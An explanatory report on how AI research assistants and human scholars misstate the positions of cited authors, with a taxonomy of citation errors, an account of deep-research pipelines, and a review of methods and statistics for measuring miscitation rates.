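# How AI research assistants misstate the positions of the authors they summarize and cite

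## What counts as misstating an author's position

AI research assistants search for documents, then use a language model to read and summarize them and write reports with citations. Perplexity is one, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do the same when they search the web. Users rarely open the cited pages, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified Misguidance*, so the assistant's sentence about an author is often all they learn about that author. The assistant misstates the author's position when it misreports what the author asserts, denies or leaves open, or how firmly the author asserts or denies it.

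There are several ways to do this, and an invented passage makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose an economist named Lind writes:

> The small minimum wage increases of 2019 probably did not reduce employment in either of the two states we studied. Okafor uses results like these to argue for a higher national minimum wage. I reject that proposal. Our payroll records also leave out every firm with fewer than ten workers.

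A decent one-sentence summary would be "Lind finds that small minimum wage increases probably did not reduce employment in two states, and rejects Okafor's call for a national increase."

### Stance, and five ways to get it wrong

An author's stance has three parts: a claim, whether the author accepts it, rejects it or leaves it open, and how strongly. Here, Lind says the small increases probably did not cut employment in the two states. Lind also rejects, without hedging, the claim that the national minimum should go up.

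| Error | Faulty summary | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | "Lind finds that small minimum wage increases probably reduced employment in two states." | For or against. The claim and the "probably" stay as they were. |
| Flattening | "Lind examines Okafor's proposal for a higher national minimum wage." | For or against disappears, and the strength goes with it. Only the claim is left. |
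| Amplification | "Lind shows that minimum wage increases do not reduce employment." | Strength rises from "probably" to "shows". The claim grows from small past increases in two states to any increase anywhere. |
| Misattribution | "Lind calls for a higher national minimum wage." | The owner. This is a stance from the passage, but it is Okafor's. |
| Unsupported citation | "According to Lind, small minimum wage increases reduced staff turnover." | The claim. Lind takes no stance on turnover. |

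Inversion can be common even among human scholars. In 2010, Stang published a critique of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. *MyCites* (Hosseini, Eve and colleagues, 2020), a proposal for marking bad citations online, reports that of 100 randomly chosen papers that cited the critique, 94 presented it as support for the scale.

Flattening is harder to catch because the faulty summary is literally true. Lind does examine Okafor's proposal. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts citing sentences (those that report or use a source and carry the reference to it) into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Lind's treatment of Okafor is contrasting, but the flattened summary reduces it to a mention, which some readers will take for agreement. If the summary also stated that Lind agrees with Okafor, it would be an inversion.

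In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) list ways a summary can amplify a finding. It can drop the quantities, so that a result about particular people or places becomes a statement about a whole category. It can move the finding from the past tense to the present, which extends it from the sample to the world today. Or it can turn a description into advice, as in "states can safely raise their minimum wage". The faulty summary of Lind in the table does the first two. Hosseini and colleagues also report a well-documented case of people turning a description into advice. Glenton and Carlsen described how many focus groups researchers typically run, and about half of the 205 later papers they checked used the description to justify a sample size.

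A summary that attributes a view to an author who rebuts it is both a misattribution and an inversion. Lind rejects Okafor's proposal for a national increase, so a summary that says Lind wants the increase also reverses Lind's stance. If Lind had only described the proposal without taking a position, the same summary would be a misattribution but not an inversion.

A citation is unsupported if the cited source does not contain the claim, even though the claim may well be true and another paper may back it up. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* reports that a 2014 United Nations water report has at least six direct citations for a 40 percent figure that appears nowhere in it. A source can also support only part of a claim. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reprint a sentence that links high body mass to heart disease, stroke, diabetes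 and cancer but cites a study that never looked at cancer.

All five errors involve a real source, unlike invented references, where a language model makes up the source.

The same term can mean different things in different studies. In *Significance and implications of accurate and proper citations in clinical research studies*, "amplification" means citing a paper for a fact that the paper took from another source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues classify the focus group case as "over-specific", although by Peters and Chin-Yee's account it is a broadening. Seo and colleagues use "misattributed" for a claim that comes from a tangential part of the source or that the assistant has moved into a context the source does not address. They use "fabricated" for claims that are missing from a real source, which this report calls unsupported citation. These definitions affect the reported rates. Seo and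 colleagues' headline figure, that 30.6 percent of citations distort their sources, counts only fabricated and misattributed citations. Including those that contradict the source (1.1 percent) and those that amplify it (7.1 percent) would raise the figure to 38.8 percent.

### Fidelity and truth

All five summaries lack fidelity, meaning a close match with what the author wrote. Fidelity does not depend on whether the author was right. If better data later showed that employment fell in both states, Lind would be mistaken, but "Lind finds that the increases probably did not reduce employment" would still be a faithful summary. An assistant that silently corrected the mistake and reported that Lind found job losses would misstate Lind's finding, even though it would be right about employment in the two states.

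Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) test language models against this standard in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. A model asked to summarize a document should report the document's claim even if the claim is wrong. They accept a plain report of the claim, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer after it. They reject a summary that weakens "confirmed" to "claims" or inserts a word like "debunked". They consider silent inversion the worst failure, where the summary states the opposite of the source without indicating the change. None of the five terms above describes weakening "confirmed" to "claims" well. It is the opposite of amplification, since the summary keeps the author's stance but makes it weaker.

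Someone who asks whether minimum wages reduce employment wants a true answer, and an accurate summary of a bad paper is not much help. A separate disclaimer seems to solve most of this problem. An assistant can report Lind accurately and then add that later data suggest the opposite, as long as it does not attribute the correction to Lind.

### A dropped qualifier and an unclear author

The decent summary of Lind leaves out the payroll records. Is that a misstatement?

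In a one-sentence summary, this omission probably doesn't misstate Lind's position, because the claim keeps its scope and the word "probably" still shows that Lind is unsure. Cutting "in two states" instead would be worse, since the claim would then cover places that Lind never studied. Seo and colleagues roughly instruct the language model that scores their citations that a summary can leave out details if it keeps the meaning, scope and certainty of the original.

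Peters and Chin-Yee are stricter. They grant that a broad present-tense statement can make science easier to follow, and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now. But they still count any claim broader than the original, because a user who asks only for a summary has not asked for a wider conclusion. They compare the summary only with the original text and don't check whether the scientists' own generalizations were justified. This makes counting easier, but it also includes some sentences that Lind might endorse.

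The payroll limit could also matter more than it seems to. If most minimum wage workers in the two states work for firms with fewer than ten people, the summary has left out the main reason to doubt the result. Readers can't tell how serious the omission is from the wording alone; they need some knowledge of the labor market.

Sometimes an author's position is unclear. Suppose Lind had written "Two states are thin support for a national increase" instead of "I reject that proposal." Lind might oppose the increase, or might only think that Okafor has argued for it badly, so "Lind opposes a national increase" would be a guess. A careful summary would report only the criticism.

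Hosseini and colleagues cite an analysis of 306 citations in ecology, in which 11.1 percent relied on one reading of an article that allowed others, sometimes including the opposite one. Asking the authors does not always settle which reading is correct, because co-authors can disagree about what their paper means and some authors have died.

Judges can disagree about whether even a plain factual sentence misstates its source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe a source whose authors built a training set for an "intent classifier", software that works out what a user wants. The citing sentence mentions a dataset "with user questions". The human annotators accepted this, reasoning that such software has to work on user questions. Of eight language models, three agreed and five marked the citation as an error. One of the five, GPT-6.1-sol, gave the reason that the source never mentions user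 questions. A study's error rate will therefore depend on whether it accepts claims that a source implies but doesn't state.

### How an assistant produces a cited report

Products differ in the details, but the work usually goes in this order.

1. The assistant turns the user's question into search queries, and a search engine returns titles, addresses and short extracts. If the best result is somebody else's article about Lind, the assistant may report Lind from that. This is secondhand citing, and Lind's own words never come into view.
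2. The assistant opens some of the results. For an article behind a paywall it may get only the abstract. Lind's abstract might give the employment result and leave the quarrel with Okafor to the body of the paper, in which case the rejection is gone before the model has written a word.
3. A model condenses what it has read into notes. "Probably" is one word out of thousands, and so is "reject".
4. A model drafts the report, often from the notes alone. If the notes read "Lind: min. wage, two states, no job loss, national increase", it has to guess how Lind feels about the national increase.
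5. The references go onto the sentences. Where one sentence merges Lind with another author but carries only Lind's reference, half of it is an unsupported citation.

A deep research system uses one or more model agents to search, take notes and write a long cited report, and different agents can handle different steps. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of three open-source systems of this kind. A "searcher" compresses the pages that the search engine finds, a "researcher" writes cited notes from the searcher's output, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. Lind's passage may have been rewritten twice before the orchestrator starts, a process that Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone.

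They checked sampled sentences against the material each agent had received, counting both missing citations and unfaithful content as mistakes. In a system named MS-Agent, the searcher summarizes one page at a time, and 0.9 percent of its sentences contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarizes all the pages from a query together, and 62 percent did. The two systems run different models, so merging sources may not explain the whole difference. Merging is still the stage at which an assistant is most likely to mix up Lind and Okafor.

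Copying an author's words verbatim is not always safer than summarizing them. Hirsch and colleagues found fault with only 3.8 percent of AI-Q's copied extracts, but with 6.4 percent of MS-Agent's, a higher rate than for MS-Agent's one-page summaries. The faulty extracts had lost necessary context. In Lind's case, quoting only "grounds for a higher national minimum wage" under Lind's name would be a misattribution, even though the words are exact.

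A mistake made in an early step can also pass through the later ones uncorrected. In one chain that Hirsch and colleagues traced, the searcher made up a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it accurately. Comparing the final report with the notes would not have revealed the error. The last step can also introduce errors of its own. MS-Agent's finished reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the source.

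### Errors per citation, per summary and per report

A rate of misstatement means little unless it specifies what is being counted, such as citations or whole reports. Suppose that 5 percent of an assistant's citations are wrong, that errors are independent, and that a report has 20 citations. Each citation is right with probability 0.95, so all 20 are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 64 percent. The company that sells the assistant could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy even though nearly two in three such reports would contain an error.

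Rates per summary have a similar problem. Peters and Chin-Yee count a summary as generalized if it contains at least one broad claim, so a summary with one counts the same as a summary with five, and a longer summary has more chances to include a broad claim.

Real errors are not independent, so the simple formula can mislead. Seo and colleagues found that 13.1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations were fabricated or misattributed by their definition, and its responses averaged 12.7 citations. If the errors were independent, about 83 percent of responses would contain at least one such citation. The actual share was 62.9 percent, presumably because bad citations cluster in some responses and because some responses cite far more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same rate per citation, 12.3 percent, but averaged only 5.3 citations per response, and 35.6 percent of its responses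 contained a bad one. Sonnet therefore looks nearly twice as bad as Haiku when measured by response, but most of that difference probably comes from how much it cites.

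## How misstatement is measured

Researchers use four methods to identify the bad citations counted in these rates: experts compare the citing sentence with the source, a classifier tests whether the source supports the sentence, a model scores how far the information has changed, or a language model judges the citation against a rubric. No method catches all five errors, and nearly every method misses flattening.

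### Experts who read both texts

Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, had five life science students check citations to 100 highly cited papers. For each citation, the student received the paragraph around it and the full text of the cited paper, and then did three things:

1. Mark the words that report on the cited paper.
2. Find up to five passages in the cited paper that bear on those words.
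3. Label the citation as accurate or as one of seven kinds of error.

The errors range from contradicting the cited paper to misquoting a number. If a citation had several errors, the student recorded only the most serious, so a sentence that inverts one finding and exaggerates another counts only as a contradiction. Of the 3,063 citations, 39.2 percent had some error. Contradictions of the source made up 3.0 percent of all citations, and oversimplifications or overgeneralizations made up 3.6 percent. The largest group, 13.6 percent, left it unclear what the citing paper had taken from the source, often because several references shared one bracket. The overall error rate is therefore much higher than the share of citations that misstate a position.

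The students often disagreed about the labels. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when one label dominates. Suppose two annotators each call 90 of 100 citations accurate. Even if they picked those 90 at random, they would agree on about 82 citations, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

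If the two annotators agree on 90 of 100 citations and would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Sarol's students had an agreement score of 0.96 on which sentences report on the cited paper, but only 0.18 on the error labels in the first round and 0.31 in the second. They then resolved their disagreements in pairs, and one of them reviewed everything at the end. This probably made the labels more consistent, but a different group of students might have chosen different ones.

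He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report better agreement in *Understanding before verifying*, with a kappa of 0.75 among three information scientists who sorted 1,444 citations in their own field into six categories. They had revised their guidelines after several pilot rounds. Their "contradicted" category, which requires the source to explicitly state the opposite, is close to inversion. Their "partially supported" category covers overgeneralization and overstated strength, so it includes amplification as well as other claims that go beyond the source.

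"Lind examines Okafor's proposal" would probably count as accurate in both studies, because it agrees with the source and neither study has a label for omitting an author's stance.

### Entailment tests

A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence. An entailment classifier takes the source and the citing sentence as input and labels the source as entailing the sentence, contradicting it, or doing neither.

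Given Lind's passage, a perfect classifier would mark "Lind finds that small minimum wage increases probably reduced employment" as contradicted. It would mark the invented claim about staff turnover as "neither". "Lind shows that minimum wage increases do not reduce employment" would also be marked "neither", because evidence from two states can't establish a general claim, so the amplification would get the same label as the unsupported citation. The flattened summary would count as supported even though it leaves out Lind's rejection, because entailment doesn't require a sentence to include everything in the source.

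The labels in two real datasets don't separate inversions from other errors, so neither dataset yields a rate of inversion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, reuse citations that other researchers had sorted into fully substantiated, partially substantiated, unsubstantiated and impossible to substantiate. Because they want to detect errors rather than grade them, they relabel both the partially substantiated and the unsubstantiated citations as "contradict", so a mild exaggeration counts as a contradiction. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), from a yearly evaluation of search systems, uses the labels full, partial and no support, so an inversion has no label of its own.

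Most papers are too long for the smaller classifiers, so a search step first picks out the sentences that seem relevant. But when Sarol and colleagues retrieved the top 20 sentences from each cited paper, they missed almost half of the sentences their annotators had marked as evidence.

The effect shows up in the classifier's F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of a label's uses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds):

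F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Sarol's best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.52 with retrieved sentences, and the same kind of classifier reached 0.75 with the evidence the annotators had picked.

The citing sentence can also cause measurement errors when only part of it reports the source. In "Wage floors remain controversial, but small increases did no harm in two states (Lind), so our city should act," only the middle part reports Lind. A classifier that checks the whole sentence may flag it because Lind never mentions the city. He et al. also saw models fail to match an author's name and year to the paper they were given, and then mark faithful citations as errors.

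To fix this, they have a language model rewrite the sentence before they check it. The model keeps the part that the reference covers, makes "The study" its subject, and joins the claims with "and". The example would become "The study found that small increases did no harm in two states." The full system also uses a language model to find the evidence. Compared with the usual two-step method, it raised macro-F1 by an average of 10 percent for generative language models and 12 percent for smaller classifiers.

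I would expect one side effect, though.

The rewriting model also separates out whatever the citing author has added, which He and colleagues say can include generalizations. If the citing author has wrongly extended Lind's result to every state, the rewrite may remove that error before anyone checks for it.

### Graded scores of information change

A graded score uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, paired findings from papers with sentences from news stories and tweets. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field rated the information in each pair from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). Wright and colleagues then trained models to predict the rating.

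To score a citation this way, one has to know which finding it refers to, and authors usually cite a whole paper. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, who applied the score to about 13 million citations, solve this by taking the best match. They compare the citing sentence with every sentence in the source that a classifier recognizes as a result or conclusion, and keep the highest score:

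fidelity(citing sentence) = max over all findings f in the source of score(citing sentence, f)

A citing sentence's recorded fidelity is its highest score against any finding in the cited paper, so it is an upper bound on the sentence's fidelity to the finding its author had in mind. If the sentence scores 2 against that finding and 4 against another, the recorded fidelity is 4. The bound assumes that the classifier has recognized the intended finding and that the model scores the pairs correctly. If the classifier overlooks the sentence that states the intended finding, a faithful citation can get a low score.

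The scale itself is a bigger problem for measuring misstated positions. In the annotators' instructions, "Overconsumption of sugar leads to diabetes" gets a 5 when paired with a sentence saying that a link is likely. Changing how certain a claim is, such as by turning "probably" into "shows", doesn't lower the score. The instructions also tell annotators to ignore phrases like "the researchers showed", which makes it easy to miss that a view belongs to somebody else.

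A low score of 2 can't identify an inversion, because both near-opposite and compatible sentences can receive it. "Overconsumption of sugar causes diabetes" and "Sugar is good for your health" get a 2. So do two sentences about neighboring steps in the same process, one saying that sugar raises blood glucose and the other that high glucose raises the risk of diabetes. Chen and colleagues warn that their scores do not correspond directly to miscitation.

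Amplification has to be measured on its own scale, so Wright and colleagues used separate models for changes in strength, one for certainty and one for causal claims. The causal model distinguishes between no stated relationship, a correlation, a cause under some conditions, and an unconditional cause.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) score overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They took 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers and had eight language models find the evidence for each claim in the rest of the paper. The models then scored each claim, first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review. Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the models' scores (0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that can be used for ordered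 scales).

In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the wording. A claim to "formally prove" that a set of points converges scored 0.85, while a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The 1-to-5 scale misses this kind of difference.

RIGOURATE compares authors' claims with their own evidence, not with how others cite them. If Lind's abstract overstates Lind's results, an assistant that repeats the abstract represents Lind's claim accurately, but the claim should still get a high overstatement score. Applying the method to citations would require replacing the author's claim with the citing sentence, and the 30 human-rated claims don't show how well that would work.

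### LLM judges with a rubric

An LLM judge reads the citing sentence, all or part of the source, and a definition of each label, then returns a label. This is the most flexible method because its designers can define any error they think of, including flattening. It is also practical to run on thousands of citations. Seo and colleagues used an LLM judge to produce their error rates.

Researchers usually check a judge's labels by comparing some of them with an expert's. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, the judge and the main expert reached a kappa of 0.82 on labels. Kappa rose to 0.87 when the labels were converted to points, partly because "minor omission" and "consistent" earn the same number of points, so a judge that overlooks a minor omission still agrees with the expert.

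In the TREC evaluation, some human judges labeled each sentence from scratch, while others saw GPT-4o's label first and could correct it. The second group's agreement with GPT-4o is weaker evidence that its labels were correct, because people tend to leave a plausible label alone.

Most methods miss flattening. The closest thing to a working measure is to count the contrasting sentences that an assistant turns into mentions, but judges find it hard to label the sentences consistently. When Liu, Chen and colleagues had two different models label the same sentences, the models agreed on 72.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.52.

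Judges also need to see the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes results from MisCiteBench, a set of 6,350 expert-validated miscitations. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the source was accessible and fell to 66 to 80 percent when it was paywalled.

### VeriCite, a test with errors made on purpose

*How Are Citations Wrong?*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, introduces VeriCite, a dataset that shows in more detail which errors LLM judges recognize. Each of its 1,453 citations has a passage from the source and one of ten labels.

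Most of the errors are deliberate alterations of correct citations. Some came from an earlier dataset of distorted citations, and two researchers classified each one by type of error. For the rest, annotators started from questions and answers about language technology papers. They turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, altered it to fit one of the error categories, and explained why it was now wrong.

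The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among eight models, all set to reason through the problem before answering.

| Label | What is wrong | Citations | F1 | Closest of the five errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 | |
| No Evidence | The source has nothing to support the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 | Unsupported citation |
| Entity Error | A name, place or other specific detail | 116 | 0.39–0.55 | |
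| Opposite | Positive has become negative, or the reverse | 92 | 0.62–0.75 | Inversion |
| Numeric Error | A key number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 | |
| Over-Generalization | A specific finding has become a broad one | 74 | 0.28–0.53 | Amplification |
| Over-Specific | A general finding has become a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 | |
| Tortured Phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 | |
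| Partial Evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 | Unsupported citation |
| Other | Anything else | 18 | 0.00–0.06 | |

"Opposite" matches inversion well. "Over-Generalization" matches amplification of a claim's breadth, but its definition doesn't mention certainty, so it is unclear which category would cover a dropped "probably". No category matches flattening, so a judge following these definitions would most likely label "Lind examines Okafor's proposal" as correct.

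The models were much better at identifying inversion than amplification. The best F1 score on Over-Generalization, 0.53 from GPT-6.1-sol, is below the worst on Opposite, 0.62 from Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model can spot an error but pick the wrong category, so a low F1 doesn't always mean that it accepted a bad citation.

The human labels are uncertain. Agreement between two annotators (kappa) was 0.763 on distorted citations from the earlier dataset and 0.634 on the new ones. Both values count as substantial, but they come from only 15 and 49 citations, so a few different answers would change kappa a lot.

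Macro-F1 over all ten labels (on a scale of 0 to 100) ranged, with reasoning, from 47.3 for Qwen3-14B to 60.1 for the much larger Qwen-3.5. The "Other" label lowers these averages because almost no model ever got it right and it makes up a tenth of the score, although it covers only 18 citations. Without it, GPT-6.1-sol would rise from 59 to about 66.

Seven of the models can also answer without reasoning, and turning reasoning on raised their macro-F1 by 13.0 points on average. Scores on Over-Generalization rose sharply, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash going from 0.03 to 0.39. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception and did slightly worse with reasoning.

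Liu, Zhou and colleagues also merged the nine error labels into one, leaving only "correct" and "incorrect". With these two labels, reasoning raised average macro-F1 by just 1.4 points, to 94.5. They conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model tell similar errors apart.

That conclusion is plausible, but the two-label scores don't fit the table. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model calls correct, so F1 for "Correct" should stay between 0.78 and 0.86. Even with a perfect score on "incorrect", the two-label average could be at most 93. Seven of the eight models have reported scores above that. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has a reported score of 91.8, but its "Correct" score of 0.78 limits it to about 89. The 1.4 points, and the impression that models almost always notice when something is wrong, need checking against the raw predictions.

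Some of the judges' mistakes seem to come from being too lenient. One citing sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus classified this as a minor typo and accepted the citation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that a dataset had 278 more annotations than its predecessor, then accepted "300 more" as a reasonable approximation. Many human readers would accept that too, so part of the disagreement is about how strict a judge should be.

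### What altered citations can and cannot show

When a citation has been altered, the annotator knows what changed. Altered citations also provide plenty of rare errors. Sarol and colleagues went through 3,063 natural citations to find 92 contradictions, while VeriCite has 92 in a set less than half the size. Altered citations are therefore useful for comparing judges and finding which kinds of change a judge misses.

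Artificial errors can't show how common each kind of error is, because the researchers chose the mix. In VeriCite, about 65 percent of the citations are wrong. Artificial errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. The model is given the relevant passage instead of having to find it in a long paper, and an inversion may come down to one added "not". The authors who cited Stang's critique as support for the scale it attacks had misunderstood the purpose of the whole paper. A model could do well on VeriCite's "Opposite" category and still miss that kind of error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found published examples of every category except "Other", so these kinds of error do occur in published work, though the proportions in VeriCite are artificial.

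Results on natural errors look far worse, but they are hard to compare. In February 2024, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.09 on the citations that Sarol and colleagues classed as inaccurate, and their best trained classifier scored 0.43. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it saw only five retrieved sentences per citation. Going by the counts for the whole dataset, nearly half of the "inaccurate" citations were merely unclear about what they took from the source. Neither study is enough to work out how today's models would do on natural inversions with the full paper in view.

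### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can badly misestimate the rate of a rare error. Suppose 1,000 citations contain 20 inversions, or 2 percent. The judge flags 90 percent of the inversions (its sensitivity) and clears 97 percent of the other citations (its specificity).

| | Inverted | Not inverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 29.4 | 47.4 |
| Cleared | 2 | 950.6 | 952.6 |
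| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 47 of the 1,000 citations, but only 18 of those are real inversions. A study that reported the raw result would put the inversion rate at 4.7 percent, more than twice the true rate of 2 percent. Most of the flags are false alarms because citations without an inversion are 49 times as common as citations with one.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate can be recovered. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags, real cases and false alarms:

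flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87, or 2 percent. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which 18 of the 47 flags are real misstatements, so someone still has to read all 47.

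Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from citations that humans have also labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to include the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. This uncertainty is considerable when misstatements are rare. If the true specificity were 97 percent, an estimate of 98 percent would give a corrected misstatement rate of 3.1 percent, while an estimate of 96 percent would give 0.9 percent.

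Lee and colleagues' variance formula puts the margin of error on a 2 percent estimate at about 3 points if the judge is tested on 50 inverted citations and 200 others, so the true rate could be zero. Using 2,000 others would narrow the margin to about 1.7 points, while adding more inverted citations would hardly help. When an error is rare, most of the human effort should therefore go into measuring how often the judge raises false alarms.

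The correction can also go wrong when researchers test the judge on one assistant's citations and apply the result to another's. Suppose two assistants both invert 2 percent of their citations, but the second paraphrases more freely, and the judge's specificity on its citations is only 94 percent. The judge would flag 7.7 percent of them. Correcting that rate with the first assistant's figures would give 5.4 percent, so the second assistant would appear to invert citations nearly three times as often as the first.

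Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the judge Mistral Large graded one model's answers to biology exam questions much more accurately than another's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to two models reversed their order, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends testing the judge separately on each model's answers before comparing the models, which requires much of the labor the judge was meant to save.

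## How often human scholars misreport their sources, and why

An AI assistant's error rate is easier to judge alongside that of people who do the same job. Medicine has the most data. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have audited journals by selecting references and checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. When it doesn't, they call this a quotation error, even if the citing author didn't use quotation marks.

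*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these audits, covering about 32,000 quotations. The last column of the table gives the range that should contain a new audit's result 95 percent of the time.

| Error | Audits | Share of quotations | 95% confidence interval | Range for a new audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
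| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotation | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

About one quotation in six is wrong, and about one in twelve is seriously wrong. The lower rows add up to more than 16.9 percent because each estimate comes from a different set of audits and some auditors count secondary quotations (such as citing a review for a result it took from another paper) as minor errors.

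### Major and minor errors

In a major error, the source does not support the claim at all. In one of the first audits, De Lacey and colleagues (1985) found a statement that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but the sources cited for it never mentioned the syndrome. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives an example in which the source suggests the opposite. The citing authors wrote that their human subjects had less lead in their blood than people with kidney failure usually have. They cited a study of rats that had swallowed lead when young, whose kidney failure persisted after their blood lead had returned to normal.

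Minor errors do not change the main point. De Lacey and colleagues found a reference to "42 patients" where the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Mogull's list also includes a paper stating that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) are not associated with later cancer, when the cited study looked only at breast cancer.

By the definitions used here, the retinol sentence is an amplification, and a fairly bad one, because it extends a result about one cancer to all cancers. Yet it is in the same category as the miscounted abscesses. The major category also combines inversions with unsupported citations. The pooled human figures therefore give rates for "wrong" and "badly wrong" but not for inversion or amplification, and they don't include flattening.

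Few of the errors are trivial to the papers that contain them. In Baethge's 2020 audit of quotations of psychiatry papers, 21 percent of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message, 74 percent of intermediate importance and 5 percent negligible.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Ten years earlier, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, the same two researchers pooled 28 audits and estimated a much higher total error rate of 25.4 percent (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The two figures differ mostly because they use different denominators, not because authors had become more careful.

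An article often cites the same reference more than once. Suppose an article cites 100 references an average of 1.56 times each, for a total of 156 quotations, and an auditor finds 25 of those quotations wrong. The error rate is 25 percent if the auditor divides by the number of references, but 16 percent if they divide by the number of quotations. Most auditors had reported only the number of references, and the 2015 estimate mainly used that. For the 2025 estimate, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing quotation counts from the average of 1.56 quotations per reference in audits that had counted both. When they applied the same adjustment to the 28 older audits, the error rate fell from 25.4 percent to 17.0 percent.

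Mogull had made a similar correction in 2017 and got an error rate of 14.5 percent from 15 audits. He also left out secondary quotations where he could, reasoning that they are a fault of procedure and that the claim itself may be right.

The adjustment may go too far. The error rate was 12.7 percent in the 22 audits that needed it and 21.5 percent in the 24 that didn't. Baethge and Jergas take this as a sign that their overall estimate is conservative. The adjusted rate may be lower because some auditors checked only one quotation per reference, in which case the denominator should not have been multiplied by 1.56. Undoing the adjustment would raise the 12.7 percent to about 20, close to the rate in the other group.

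Even with a common denominator, error rates in the 2015 review ranged from 6.7 to 83 percent. Auditors apply different standards, and they find it especially hard to agree on minor errors. The one audit in that review that reported agreement separately for the two grades of error found a kappa of only 0.26 for minor ones. Sarol and colleagues found a rate of 39.2 percent in biomedical papers, which is within the range for a new audit but near the top.

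In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) avoided the problem of differing auditors by asking 2,648 researchers to each judge one real citation of their own work. The researchers judged 16.6 percent of the citations to be wrong. They know best what they meant, but they may be quick to take offense, and those who answer such a survey may not be typical. The rate did not differ significantly between disciplines, which suggests that much of the spread between earlier audits comes from how the auditors worked. Only 11.3 percent of the respondents had ever acted on an inaccurate citation of their work, so most such errors presumably stay in print.

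Baethge and Jergas found that quotation accuracy did not improve over time. The trend line is almost flat across their audits, which cover quotations published from 1984 to 2022. They suggest that their estimate may be one of the last largely free of AI's influence, which makes it a good baseline.

### Psychology, history and the gaps elsewhere

Psychologists misreport their sources about as often as doctors do. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, checked 3,347 claims about earlier research in 89 articles. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, about 19 percent of the claims left out a crucial nuance or misrepresented the research entirely. *Telephone Games*, a 2026 case study of miscitation in psychology, reports that 9.5 percent completely mischaracterized the research. About half of the errors were therefore major,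 as in medicine.

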